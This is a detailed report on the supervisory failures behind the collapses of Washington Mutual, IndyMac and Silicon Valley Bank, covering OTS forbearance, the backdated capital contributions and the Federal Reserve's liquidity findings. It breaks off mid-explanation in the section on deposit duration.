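The bank's regulatory relations officer drafted the March resolution, which was supposed to make the board deal with the weaknesses behind the downgrade. The draft endorsed a four-page slide presentation in which managers proposed either to sell the bank or to raise $3 billion to $4 billion. It did not mention the underwriting and risk-management problems that examiners had been reporting for years. The OTS's regional director sent the draft to two senior colleagues. Both objected that it required no specific corrections and pointed to the bank's history of broken promises, but the director approved it.

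The memorandum of understanding took longer. In June, OTS director John Reich told the bank's chief executive that one was coming, and the chief executive replied with emails stressing the bank's commitment and the work already under way. In July, an OTS official told the bank that the agency almost always used such a memorandum for a bank rated 3, and that "if someone were looking over our shoulders, they would probably be surprised" to find none. Another OTS email that month called the draft a "benign supervisory document".

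The OTS sent the bank a draft memorandum on August 1. It required the bank to correct every finding from the latest examination by set dates and to hire a consultant to review its risk management, underwriting, managers and board. Three days later the bank asked to drop the review of the board. The OTS agreed, although its examiners had just told the directors that their oversight was unsatisfactory. The lawyers settled the text by August 25, but the OTS didn't sign it until September 7, or September 17 according to the FDIC. The bank closed on September 25, before some of the memorandum's deadlines.

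OTS policy generally called for stronger, formal action when an institution materially failed to keep its commitments, or when it had a composite rating of 3 and weak managers whose ability or willingness to fix problems was in doubt. The inspectors general concluded that the OTS should have followed this policy. The agency had issued a formal order to Washington Mutual in October 2007, telling it to stop violating rules against money laundering. Violations of such rules are easier to prove than poor underwriting, at least until the loans go bad, because the rules set out specific duties.

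### Why prompt corrective action never applied

Washington Mutual could lose billions and still count as well capitalized for two reasons. First, its parent put in $5 billion of new capital in 2008, which replaced most of the roughly $6.1 billion in losses the bank reported over the three quarters to June of that year. Second, reported losses lagged behind real ones. Early in 2008, managers expected to lose between $12 billion and $19 billion on home loans, but a bank records such losses gradually as borrowers fall behind.

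Depositors withdrew as much as $3 billion in a single day, and by September 24 the bank had $4.4 billion of cash left. It was about to run out of money while its capital ratios still met the highest standard. The inspectors general thought losses would eventually have pushed capital below the thresholds.

### Why the OTS didn't act sooner

The inspectors general asked OTS examiners why they had not lowered the rating for the bank's loans earlier. The examiners replied that the bank was making money and borrowers were paying, so a lower rating would have been difficult to justify. Similarly, an OTS official had written in September 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not suffered real losses. Under the agency's own guidance to examiners, however, profits and low recent losses were not enough to excuse a high exposure to credit risk.

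This explanation has the best support. It appears in an email from before the crisis and in interviews after it, and it fits the timing, since the downgrade came after the first loss. The FDIC also accepted the composite of 2 through 2007, for the same reason, even though it would have to pay if the bank failed.

The OTS made matters worse by relying on the bank's promises. It used the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had corrected the problems examiners found. Examiners said they checked the entries themselves and signed the status reports, but the inspectors general found signatures on only three of the eight reports they reviewed. The inspectors general then asked about 39 criticisms that still appeared open. The OTS showed that the bank had resolved 16. Another 16 dated from 2008 and were still open when the bank failed. For the remaining seven, the OTS either had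 no evidence of a correction or had replaced the old finding with a new one on the same subject. The OTS introduced its own tracking system in October 2007 but did not fully use it for Washington Mutual, the largest thrift it supervised. It told the inspectors general that it knew of no other thrift missing from the system.

When examiners found serious problems in a department, the bank often gained more time by replacing the manager and asking the OTS to give the new one a chance to fix them. Each request was reasonable by itself, but the OTS had no rule for how many new managers could try to fix the same problem. By 2005, an OTS official was describing the bank's slow target dates as "fine for WAMU".

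Critics of the OTS have put more weight on its funding. The agency relied on fees from the thrifts it supervised, and 12 to 15 percent of those fees came from Washington Mutual. That share of the 2008 total, $267 million, is $32 million to $40 million. A thrift could also switch to a bank charter and pay its fees to another supervisor. The subcommittee's 2011 report criticized a culture in which supervisors treated banks "as constituents rather than arms-length regulated entities". The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* described the problem as regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to promote the interests of the firms it supervised.

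The evidence that fees changed any particular decision is weak. Neither inspector general pointed to a document in which an official went easy on the bank to protect the agency's income. The OTS also spent more time examining the bank each year, from about 17,800 hours in 2003 to 31,500 in 2007. And the FDIC, which collected no premiums from Washington Mutual between 2003 and 2006, left the same rating unchallenged. The idea of the bank as a "constituent" fits 2008 better, when the OTS let it draft one enforcement document and soften the other. But an agency trying to keep a large bank from failing in a crisis might have done the same regardless of fees.

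Congress abolished the OTS in July 2010, three months after the subcommittee's hearing on Washington Mutual. The OCC took over supervising federal thrifts. The reform removed the agency that depended most on one institution but kept the method of funding, since the OCC is also funded by the banks it supervises.

The last explanation is that senior officials overruled tougher subordinates. The clearest case is the March 2008 resolution, which the regional director approved over the objections of two regional managers. Thorson called the decision troubling and noted that the same director had let IndyMac backdate a capital contribution. Before 2008, however, much of the leniency came from staff who dealt with the bank directly. In June 2006, an OTS official said the negative findings were "not so serious" that they outweighed the bank's progress. For most of the period, the main problem was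 that people at several levels of the agency deferred to management. In 2008, after the OTS had finally decided that the bank needed more than a letter, the main problem became slow escalation.

### The FDIC outside the door

The FDIC had its own full-time examiner at Washington Mutual and saw the danger somewhat earlier than the OTS did. It lowered the bank's rating from B to B/C in 2004. In mid-2005 its examiner wrote that the loans were riskier than they appeared by the usual performance measures and might suffer in a bad economy. The rating fell to C in 2007, D in early 2008 and E by that summer. Rymer (2010), the FDIC's inspector general, explained in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* that these ratings were internal, so the bank never received them.

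The findings also did not affect what the bank paid for deposit insurance. Premiums depended on capital and on the OTS's rating, and the FDIC could not charge banks in the safest category while its fund was above a legal target. Washington Mutual therefore paid nothing from 2003 to 2006. The FDIC charged it $216 million for the next six quarters, but a credit from Congress covered all but $51 million of that.

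To learn more, the FDIC needed to send in more examiners. Before 2005 this had been easy, because the FDIC directly supervised a smaller bank with the same parent and the OTS often used FDIC staff in its own examinations. In January 2005 the parent merged that bank into Washington Mutual, and the FDIC became only a second supervisor.

By law, the FDIC could examine any insured bank if its own board judged that necessary. But in 2002 it agreed to limit this power, partly to spare banks duplicate examinations. Under the agreement, it had to rely as far as possible on the main supervisor's work. To examine a bank itself, it had to show either that the bank presented "heightened risk", which meant a composite rating of 3 or worse or too little capital, or that the bank's condition was deteriorating enough to cause trouble soon. Internal emails show that the OTS treated the deterioration condition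 as if it also required a composite rating of 3, although the agreement did not say so.

The OTS set that composite rating. As long as it rated the bank 2, it could tell the FDIC there was no case for a closer look, and without one the FDIC had little evidence for a lower rating. The FDIC's statement to the subcommittee, *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), called the arrangement "circular".

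The FDIC asked to take part in examinations every year from 2005 to 2008:

- In 2005 the OTS let it in but refused to let it review Long Beach's subprime business, because Long Beach still belonged to the parent company.
- In September 2006 the OTS turned it down, arguing that the FDIC had not disagreed with any OTS finding. Headquarters officials reversed this two months later. Meanwhile, the FDIC's examiner went about four months without a desk in the bank's new headquarters or access to its electronic files for supervisors.
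- In 2007 the OTS barred it from the bank's home loan files. The FDIC wanted to test whether the bank was following the new mortgage guidance. The OTS answered that it would not review the files for this itself until the bank had had time to change its practices.
- In 2008 the OTS objected that nine FDIC examiners were too many, and again kept them away from the loan files.

The OTS had some grounds for its position. Two teams can burden a bank with the same questions and leave its staff unsure who is in charge, and the FDIC had signed the agreement. But reviewing loan files was the FDIC's best way to check the underwriting that worried both agencies, and the OTS kept the FDIC from seeing those files as the risk grew.

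The FDIC's own record also weakens its complaint, because it did not challenge any OTS composite rating before 2008. Its officials believed that future risks belonged in their private rating and that a composite of 2 was right for a bank whose loans were still performing. The information the FDIC obtained from its visits did not change this view until mid-2008. Better access might have led it to challenge the OTS earlier, but it was judging the bank by much the same standard.

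The two agencies eventually disagreed over how much capital Washington Mutual needed. In May 2008 the FDIC told the OTS that it estimated the bank would need another $5 billion to survive bad conditions. The OTS rejected the estimate, saying the analysis did not follow standard accounting rules. The FDIC replied that a stress test isn't supposed to follow them, since its purpose is to estimate losses that the accounts don't yet include. The OTS offered no estimate of its own. In August it responded with the bank's projections, which relied on the credit card business to restore profits in 2009, an assumption the FDIC found implausible.

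The FDIC wanted the $5 billion written into the memorandum of understanding, but settled for a requirement that the bank prepare a contingency plan for capital. It also wanted a composite rating of 4, because under OTS guidance a 4 carried a strong presumption of formal enforcement. Its regional staff sent their reasons to the OTS on August 11. On September 8 the FDIC's head of supervision raised the matter with the OTS's chief operating officer, who replied that the regional offices had not finished their discussions and that the FDIC should follow the protocol. Two days later the FDIC told the bank's new chief executive directly that it intended to assign a 4. OTS officials opposed the change at an FDIC board meeting on September 16, then agreed to it on September 18, a week before the bank closed.

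The FDIC could have issued an enforcement order itself, but it first had to recommend action to the OTS in writing, wait 60 days, and then win a vote of its own board, where the OTS's director had a seat. In an emergency it could skip the wait, but it still needed the vote. FDIC officials briefly considered this and decided that persuading the OTS to change the rating would be easier. If they had made a formal recommendation when they first disagreed in May, the 60 days would have ended in July.

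After the failure, both inspectors general pressed the FDIC to renegotiate the 2002 agreement. They argued that a bank this large threatened the insurance fund by its size alone, and that the FDIC should not have to prove anything more to gain access to it. The FDIC proposed new terms covering its presence at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and its access to their staff and information. Its board approved a revised agreement in July 2010.

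### Reich's defense

John Reich ran the OTS from August 2005 until February 2009 and had earlier been vice chairman of the FDIC. He argued in his testimony to the subcommittee (Reich 2010, *Statement of John M. Reich*) that Washington Mutual failed because of a panic. Bear Stearns had collapsed in March 2008 and IndyMac in July. In September the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the insurer AIG needed a bailout. Depositors then withdrew $16.4 billion from Washington Mutual in ten days. On October 3, eight days after the bank closed, the government raised the limit on deposit insurance to $250,000. Reich believed that the bank would have survived if its crisis had come two weeks later.

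Much of this is sound. The inspectors general agreed that withdrawals led the OTS to close the bank, and nobody disputes that the bank still met its capital requirements. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reported that neither the inspectors general nor the Senate panel blamed supervisors for the failure itself. FDIC examiners also told the inspectors general that no one could have predicted how sharply house prices would fall or how completely the market for reselling mortgages would shut.

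The claim about deposit insurance is weaker. According to the FDIC, fully insured customers were also withdrawing their money, and a higher limit would not have helped them directly. The bank's own condition also contributed to the withdrawals. It had already lost $6.1 billion in nine months, and other lenders were cutting its credit because its loans were deteriorating. The FDIC thought that the losses still to come had made the bank unviable. Reich himself called the question of whether it would later have failed for lack of capital "pure conjecture". A rescue in October might have kept the bank open, but its mortgages would still have been unsound.

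The OTS was also responsible for supervising liquidity. If the bank failed because it ran out of cash, the agency has to explain why it gave the bank its best score for liquidity in September 2007.

Reich added that the law forced thrifts to concentrate on real estate. That left Washington Mutual exposed to falling house prices, especially in California and Florida, where it had made most of its home loans. But the law didn't require it to lend without checking incomes, or to let borrowers' debts grow every month. Reich accepted part of this criticism, calling his failure to eliminate stated-income loans his "greatest regret" as a regulator. He said he had been swayed by the argument that West Coast lenders had made them for more than 20 years with few losses. An OTS official wrote in an October 2008 email that once regulators accepted such loans, they were "on the figurative bridge to nowhere".

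Reich said that he was generally inclined to agree to the FDIC's requests for access. In 2001, as a senior FDIC official, he had persuaded the OTS to reverse its refusal to let FDIC examiners into Superior Bank, a thrift in Illinois, but too late to save the bank. Under Reich, the OTS later refused similar requests at Washington Mutual.

The inspectors general said any conclusion about whether tougher supervision would have saved the bank was speculative, but they thought forceful action in 2006 or 2007 might have made the board limit the losses. By 2008 it was too late for a stricter memorandum to prevent the loans, because the bank had already made them.

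### The sale to JPMorgan Chase

The OTS closed Washington Mutual on September 25, 2008, and the FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion. Earlier that year JPMorgan had offered about $7 billion, but the bank's managers chose to raise capital from private investors and stay independent. JPMorgan took over all the deposits, including the uninsured ones, and branches opened the next day. JPMorgan did not assume some of the bank's other debts, and shareholders lost their investment.

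The insurance fund lost nothing in the sale. The FDIC estimated that liquidating the bank would have cost the fund between $25.3 billion and $57.8 billion, and the midpoint of $41.5 billion would have emptied it. Because the fund had no loss, the law did not require a review of the failure, and the inspectors general investigated it on their own initiative.

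## IndyMac: how a supervisor helped a thrift avoid the capital trigger

Washington Mutual's reported capital never fell far enough to trigger prompt corrective action, but capital did fall that far at IndyMac Bank, another OTS thrift, which failed eleven weeks earlier. When IndyMac reached the threshold in the spring of 2008, the OTS's regional director let it report money it received in May as if it had held the money in March.

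### A lender that sold its loans

IndyMac was a mortgage lender in Pasadena, California. It bought a small savings association in 2000, partly to gain access to insured deposits. Its assets grew from $5.1 billion to more than $30 billion by early 2008, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). In 2006 it made or bought more than $90 billion of mortgages and packaged most of them into securities, which it sold.

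IndyMac specialized in Alt-A loans, which typically require little or no proof of the borrower's income, assets or job. It had applicants sign a request for their tax returns but seldom sent the form to the tax authorities. One IndyMac official called the form a "scare tactic". In 2007 IndyMac lent $926,000 against a one-acre lot in Florida to a borrower who claimed to earn $50,000 a month. The appraiser had valued the lot at $1.43 million by comparing it with properties that already had houses on them. The borrower paid $5,389 before defaulting, and the lot later went on sale for $599,000. Auditors picked this loan as one of the weakest in a sample of delinquent loans, so it isn't typical, but IndyMac's procedures had not stopped it.

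Bad loans did IndyMac little harm as long as it could sell them. In the second half of 2007 buyers disappeared, and IndyMac was left with $10.7 billion of loans it had meant to sell. It had only 33 branches, so it had few ordinary depositors. About a third of its funding came from a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of the government-sponsored banks that lend to mortgage lenders. To replace other funding, it turned to brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers and place with banks. These rose from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008.

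### Seven years of examinations

| Examination began | Assets | Composite rating | Matters for the board | Corrective actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | $5.7 billion | 2, then 3 in August | 2 | 19 |
| July 2002 | $7.1 billion | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Sept. 2003 | $10.6 billion | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Nov. 2004 | $15.0 billion | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Nov. 2005 | $18.3 billion | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Jan. 2007 | $26.5 billion | 2 | 3 | 7 |
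| Jan. 2008 | $31.3 billion | 3 in January, 5 in June | 10 | 24 |

The OTS sent as many as 40 examiners to IndyMac at a time, but the number of corrections it asked for fell from 19 to 7 while the thrift more than quadrupled in size.

The August 2001 downgrade was the exception. OTS and FDIC examiners set the rating together, and the OTS asked IndyMac to slow its growth until it had fixed its problems. Assets then fell from $7.4 billion to $7.1 billion over the next year. The OTS restored the 2 rating in 2002, and by the next examination IndyMac had grown by half. The episode suggests that IndyMac's managers responded when supervisors did more than list findings, though a single case can't prove that the downgrade caused the pause.

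After that, the OTS tended to record problems but not pursue them. Examiners objected to IndyMac's narrow definition of subprime loans, which allowed it to hold less capital, but in its 2004 report the OTS let IndyMac keep the definition, to simplify matters. Examiners had found inflated appraisals in 2001 but explained them to managers in person and in memos, leaving the details out of the examination report. In 2007 they found borrowers paying appraisers directly and appraisers valuing homes they had not visited, but the OTS did not require IndyMac to act.

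The OTS did not examine IndyMac's Conduit Division until 2007, the year the thrift shut it down. The division bought loans in bulk from other lenders, $31 billion of them in 2006. IndyMac's internal auditors had criticized it in 2005, and its outside auditor did so in 2006. One examiner later told the inspector general that he thought the loans had deserved a rating of 3 and that he regretted not examining the division more thoroughly. The examiner in charge had considered the risk manageable. At Washington Mutual, by contrast, examiners repeatedly reviewed the underwriting that eventually caused the bank to fail.

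Rising house prices made it easy to be satisfied. In an email about another division, an OTS examiner called them "a wonderful deodorant to any sloppy or loose underwriting". OTS officials told the Los Angeles Times (*IndyMac's shuffle ran over depositors*) that in early 2007 they had become concerned about IndyMac's strength. Yet the OTS rated it 2 on every component in the examination it finished that March.

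### The first restrictions

The OTS began its 2008 examination of IndyMac four months early and cut the thrift's composite rating to 3 on January 17. OTS guidance presumed formal enforcement against a 3-rated thrift whose condition was deteriorating rapidly. In February, IndyMac's parent reported a quarterly loss of $509 million. The OTS still took no enforcement action for five months.

In April emails, the examiner in charge raised the possibility of enforcement but worried that a formal order would be public and make it harder for IndyMac to raise capital. The assistant regional director answered that the OTS had a duty to take appropriate action and that publicity should not decide the matter. The OTS took no action until June. The examiners later told the inspector general that they did not think earlier enforcement had been warranted. That makes it harder to say they were holding back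 from a step they believed necessary, although the exchange looks like forbearance because the examiner in charge considered enforcement and gave a reason against it.

The first enforcement action against IndyMac was a memorandum of understanding, which took effect on June 20, 2008. It required IndyMac to plan for more capital, fewer problem loans and steadier funding, but no court could enforce it. Its clearest prohibition was on paying dividends without OTS approval, but IndyMac's parent had already suspended its common stock dividend. The OTS also cut IndyMac's rating from 3 to 5 on June 20.

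The OTS placed real limits on IndyMac's business on July 1, ten days before the thrift closed. In a directive, still an informal measure, it told IndyMac to shut its main mortgage lending units. IndyMac had already assumed these closures in its forecast the week before. The OTS also lowered IndyMac's capital category from well capitalized to adequately capitalized, which legally barred the thrift from accepting brokered deposits without an FDIC waiver. On July 3 the OTS presented a cease-and-desist order but never executed it.

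On June 26, Senator Charles Schumer published a letter suggesting that IndyMac was close to failure, and customers withdrew $1.55 billion over the next 15 days. OTS officials blamed the letter for the failure. The regional director told the inspector general that it had also driven away an investor considering putting in about $1 billion, but the head of the investment firm denied this and said the firm had never been seriously interested. The letter probably determined the date of the closure. But the OTS had already given IndyMac a rating of 5 on June 20, and on June 25, the day before the letter, IndyMac forecast that its total capital would drop to 7.28 percent of risk-weighted assets, which would make it undercapitalized.

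### The $18 million

In its filing for the quarter that ended on March 31, 2008, IndyMac reported total capital of 10.26 percent of risk-weighted assets, above the 10 percent it needed to count as well capitalized. The second report, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), explains how it stayed above that threshold.

IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the quarter's accounts and proposed several adjustments. These adjustments, added to others that IndyMac had left unrecorded from 2007, would have pushed the ratio below 10 percent. On May 9, IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with the Ernst & Young partner and Darrel Dochow, the director of the OTS's Western region. The chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record a May contribution from its parent company as capital at March 31, and Dochow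 agreed.

The parent paid in $50 million that day, nearly six weeks after the quarter had ended. Its board had intended the money for the second quarter. IndyMac assigned $18 million of it to the first quarter, the amount it needed to be well capitalized. There was some evidence that IndyMac had wanted to backdate all $50 million and that Dochow had allowed only the smaller sum. Dochow did not ask for supporting documents.

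His approval removed two outside checks on IndyMac. As a well-capitalized thrift, it could keep taking brokered deposits without a waiver from the FDIC. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, had also warned that it would not sign off on the quarter unless IndyMac accepted several of the adjustments. Without that sign-off, IndyMac could not have filed a complete quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission on May 15. Ernst & Young accepted the backdating solely because the OTS had approved it.

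Accounting rules did let a parent's promise to pay count as capital, but only if the parent had signed a binding note before the quarter ended and then paid promptly. A senior OTS official told the inspector general in September 2008 that IndyMac had recorded such a note, but had to report in October that none existed. After the second report came out, an OTS spokesman said these cases came down to "a piece of paper in a file", according to the International Business Times article *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*.

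This defense has some merit, because the parent had about $18.3 million in cash on March 31 and could have signed a note and honored it. But the parent hadn't promised the money, and a note signed before the end of the quarter would have committed the parent before anyone knew how much IndyMac needed. By May 9 the auditor had worked out the shortfall, so IndyMac could choose an amount to match.

### What the delay cost

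Without the backdating, IndyMac would have lost its top capital category about seven weeks sooner. Losing it sooner would not have prevented the bad loans, most of which IndyMac had made before it abandoned its riskiest products in August 2007. The contribution was also tiny compared with the $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new money that IndyMac needed to survive, according to a March estimate by FDIC analysts.

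The Los Angeles Times argued in *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac* that without the backdating, the FDIC might have sold the thrift at no cost to the insurance fund, as it did with Washington Mutual. This seems optimistic, because IndyMac had few branches to offer a buyer. The FDIC took it over in July and did not sign even a letter of intent for a sale until December 31. The clearest harm from the backdating was that the FDIC lost an early chance to restrict IndyMac's funding and readers of the accounts got a false picture of its strength. At the end of 2008, the FDIC estimated the loss to the insurance fund at $10.7 billion, about a third of the thrift's assets.

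The OTS had a second chance to act in May. In the same quarterly filing, IndyMac disclosed that rating agencies had downgraded many of its mortgage securities in April. If it had applied the new ratings to its March accounts, total capital would have been 9.27 percent, even with the backdated figures. OTS rules allowed the agency to lower a thrift's capital category after an event like this, and the inspector general thought it should have done so, but the OTS waited until July 1.

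### Five other thrifts

The backdating came to light because Ernst & Young had written a note of the conference call. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the auditor's papers after IndyMac failed, and the note reached the Treasury's inspector general through the FDIC's inspector general. When the Treasury's inspector general asked about similar cases, the OTS identified five more. The report does not name them, but American Banker's *Watchdog Report Sharply Criticizes OTS for Backdating* cites sources who said one was BankUnited, of Florida.

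| Thrift | OTS region | Money arrived | Counted in quarter ending | What the OTS did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | Western | May 2008 | March 2008 | Approved it in advance |
| 1 | Southeast | August 2008 | June 2008 | Ordered it |
| 2 | Southeast | July 2008 | June 2008 | Objected, then let it stand |
| 3 | Western | July 2008 | June 2008 | Found out in December, too late to require a correction |
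| 4 | Northeast | January 2007 | December 2006 | Questioned it, then accepted it |
| 5 | Southeast | October and November 2007 | September 2007 | Made the thrift reverse it |

The inspector general judged the backdating improper in all six cases. The case of the first unnamed thrift was in some ways worse than IndyMac's, because the supervisor suggested the backdating. The thrift had more than 10 percent capital, but a memorandum signed in July required it to hold 15 percent. On a call in August, the OTS's senior deputy director told regional staff to ask the thrift's parent for as much of a set sum as it could provide, and to have the money counted as June capital. A regional official recalled that the region's director warned headquarters on the call that the thrift lacked the required note. By February 2009 the thrift was critically undercapitalized.

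Lower-level staff often understood the rule. At the second thrift, examiners asked an OTS accountant, who told them the same day that the money could not count. The thrift's finance chief said it had to stay well capitalized to keep using brokered deposits, and the thrift went ahead anyway. At the fourth, an examiner and a regional accountant objected, but a field manager overruled them.

Prompt corrective action set out what would happen when capital fell below a threshold, but it let the agency decide which capital figure to accept. An official who wanted to spare a thrift the consequences could no longer ignore a ratio of 9.9 percent, but he could keep the trigger from applying by helping the thrift get the ratio up to 10 percent.

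### Dochow's earlier role at Lincoln Savings

Dochow had also been involved in the decision to leave Lincoln Savings open. He had just become the Bank Board's head of supervision in Washington when the San Francisco office recommended seizing Lincoln in 1987. The board's chairman, Danny Wall, put him in charge of the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Trust Keating' Policy Assailed by House Panel* (1989). Dochow led the committee that recommended taking the case away from San Francisco, the newspaper reported in *Regulator takes heat over IndyMac*, though the board made the decision. He told Congress in 1989 that he had sensed the board's three members wanted the case settled "on a friendly basis". He also defended a 1988 memorandum of understanding that had let Lincoln stay in business.

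The government later demoted him and moved him to Seattle, where he worked as an examiner and rose again through the OTS. In 2007 he became its Western region director, responsible for both IndyMac and Washington Mutual. In March 2008 he accepted the board resolution that Washington Mutual had drafted itself.

William Black, one of the San Francisco regulators who lost the argument over Lincoln, told the Los Angeles Times that the OTS allowed IndyMac's backdating because it did not want to hand control to the FDIC. His explanation fits what the waiver would have involved, but Black was an old opponent of Dochow's, and the inspector general's report does not identify a motive. Dochow's history also cannot explain the whole pattern, because headquarters ordered one of the other backdatings and the Northeast and Southeast regions let two more stand.

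By the end of January 2009, the OTS had put Dochow on administrative leave. Dochow (2010) said in *Oral Statement of Darrel Dochow Before the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* that he retired that March. The senior deputy director who had ordered the other backdating went on leave on March 26, pending a Treasury review. Wutkowski and Poirier, in *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating by thrifts*, identified the official placed on leave that month as Scott Polakoff, by then the agency's acting head.

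## Silicon Valley Bank: what supervisors found and when

Washington Mutual and IndyMac made loans that borrowers couldn't repay, but Silicon Valley Bank put more than half its money into securities, mostly government-backed ones that were almost certain to be repaid. Those securities lost value when interest rates rose, and in March 2023 the bank's depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days. Examiners had criticized the bank's risk management since 2019 and its preparations for a run since November 2021, but they completed no measure stronger than downgrading its rating.

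Three days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review of the Fed's own supervision of the bank (Federal Reserve, 2023). At most steps, the reviewers identified stronger action that supervisors could have taken. The reviewers already knew how the bank had failed, which made the right step easier to see.

### A bank for start-ups

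Silicon Valley Bank, of Santa Clara, California, said it served nearly half of the country's venture-backed technology and life-science companies. Investors put large sums into these companies in 2020 and 2021, and the companies deposited the money at the bank. The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

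A start-up that has just raised $20 million keeps far more than the insured $250,000 in its account, so almost all of the bank's deposits were uninsured. The customers also shared the same investors and depended on the same source of funds. When venture funding fell in 2022, many of them drew down their accounts at once. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares the bank's group with other large banks, leaving out the very largest:

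| End of 2022 | Silicon Valley Bank's group | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, share of assets | 35% | 58% |
| Securities, share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Uninsured, share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Common equity Tier 1 capital ratio | 12% | 10% |

A fixed-rate security loses value when interest rates rise, because new securities pay more. For example, a $100 bond might pay $1.50 a year for six more years and then return the $100. If new six-year bonds pay 4 percent, the old bond pays $2.50 a year less than a new one. That shortfall totals $15 over six years, which is worth about $13.10 today at 4 percent interest, so a buyer will pay about $86.90 for the old bond. An owner who waits six years still gets the full $100, but one who has to sell now loses about 13 percent.

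These numbers are close to the bank's own. A federal judge found that nearly $100 billion of its securities yielded only 1.5 percent when rates were 4 percent, according to Legge in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*. The bank classed these securities as "held to maturity", meaning it intended to keep them until they were repaid. Accounting rules let a bank carry such securities at cost, but if it sells some of them, it generally has to value all of them at market prices.

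The unrealized loss on the held-to-maturity securities rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity of $15.5 billion. The loss did not reduce the bank's reported capital, which looked stronger than that of its peers, so supervisors had no grounds to intervene under the prompt corrective action rules.

### Satisfactory ratings, 2019 to 2021

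The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined Silicon Valley Bank jointly with California's banking agency. Until mid-2021, the Reserve Bank's team was about eight people from its program for regional banks. The table shows the main ratings they and their successors gave Silicon Valley Bank.

| Letter | Composite | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
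| April 13, 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 3, 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 17, 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Planned but never sent | – | – | – | 3 |

In their first three letters, covering 2018, 2019 and 2020, examiners rated management satisfactory but also recorded doubts about it. In March 2019 they wrote that "significant efforts are still needed" to bring risk management into line with official guidance. A year later they described an immature risk department without enough authority, tools or staff. In May 2021 they issued two MRAs on lending controls and called managers "reactive as opposed to proactive" in spotting some risks. But they also credited managers with "the ability and the willingness" to address supervisors' concerns, which is the test for a rating of 2 rather than 3.

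The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) concludes that examiners could have lowered that management rating to a 3 in May 2021. Managers were mostly fixing problems that examiners had found for them, and the weaknesses were basic.

The liquidity rating is harder to defend. In March 2019 examiners noted that the bank's funding was concentrated and could be withdrawn at short notice, yet they kept giving its liquidity the best possible rating. They relied on a standard measure that treats "core" deposits as stable. It excludes deposits raised through brokers and large fixed-term deposits from that category, but includes a start-up's $20 million checking account. The bank also held many securities that were easy to sell, at least while their prices were high. Because the risk looked low, the examinations were light, and one examiner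 might cover liquidity, interest rates and the investment portfolio in two or three weeks.

In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an informal action, a memorandum of understanding on information technology, but then dropped it.

### November 2021: the first urgent findings on liquidity

In February 2021 the growing SVB Financial Group moved into the Federal Reserve's program for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco got approval for a supervisory team of 20 but had filled only 15 of the posts by the end of 2022. The new team took over in July 2021 and began a liquidity examination in August.

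On November 2 it sent the bank two MRIAs and four MRAs. The first MRIA required a plan to repair liquidity management as a whole. The second criticized the bank's risk staff and auditors for failing to keep up as uninsured deposits poured in. The MRAs covered these problems:

- The bank's stress test assumed that a crisis would develop gradually, and it estimated withdrawals from banks that were not comparable.
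- The test did not distinguish properly between types of customer and account.
- The bank's limits on liquidity risk were too simple for its size.
- Its emergency funding plan relied on unrealistic assumptions, and it had not tested enough of the sources it planned to borrow from.

Sixteen months before the run on the bank, examiners had identified much of what would go wrong when withdrawals came all at once and the bank could not borrow quickly enough. They also found that the bank fell short of guidance that applied to banks of every size, so its problems went beyond slow preparation for the large-bank rules.

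But supervisors left the liquidity rating at 1 for another nine months. They saw poor procedures but plenty of liquid assets. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought the findings would have supported rating the parent's liquidity "Deficient-1", the second-lowest of the four grades for large holding companies. They argued that a bank's stress test is the main way to judge how much liquidity it needs, so supervisors who reject the test can't be confident that the bank has enough.

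That autumn the team also considered giving Deficient-1 for governance and controls, a separate part of the parent's rating. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they needed more evidence, because a different team had rated the group satisfactory only months before. Board staff granted a waiver that delayed the ratings by six months.

### April 2022: a new assumption about deposits

The bank measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. Managers estimated how net interest income, which is what a bank earns on its assets minus what it pays for funding, would change over the next year. They also measured economic value of equity, the present value of the bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities, which reflects losses that take years to reach the income statement. The board's official statement of acceptable risk included a limit for net interest income but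 not for economic value of equity.

The bank had breached its internal limit on the second measure on and off since 2017. Examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they raised weaknesses in this area only as written advice or spoken observations, which did not require the bank to correct them. The Federal Reserve's reviewers counted this among the risks supervisors had underrated, and thought the poor controls behind the breaches deserved an MRIA.

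In April 2022 the bank brought the reported risk down by changing its model. The change concerned duration, which measures how sensitive a value is to interest rates. With a duration of four years, a rise of one percentage point cuts a value by about 4 percent. Deposits have a duration too, because customers who leave their money for years at low interest give the bank cheap funding, which becomes more valuable to it as rates rise. An invented bank shows how much the assumption matters:

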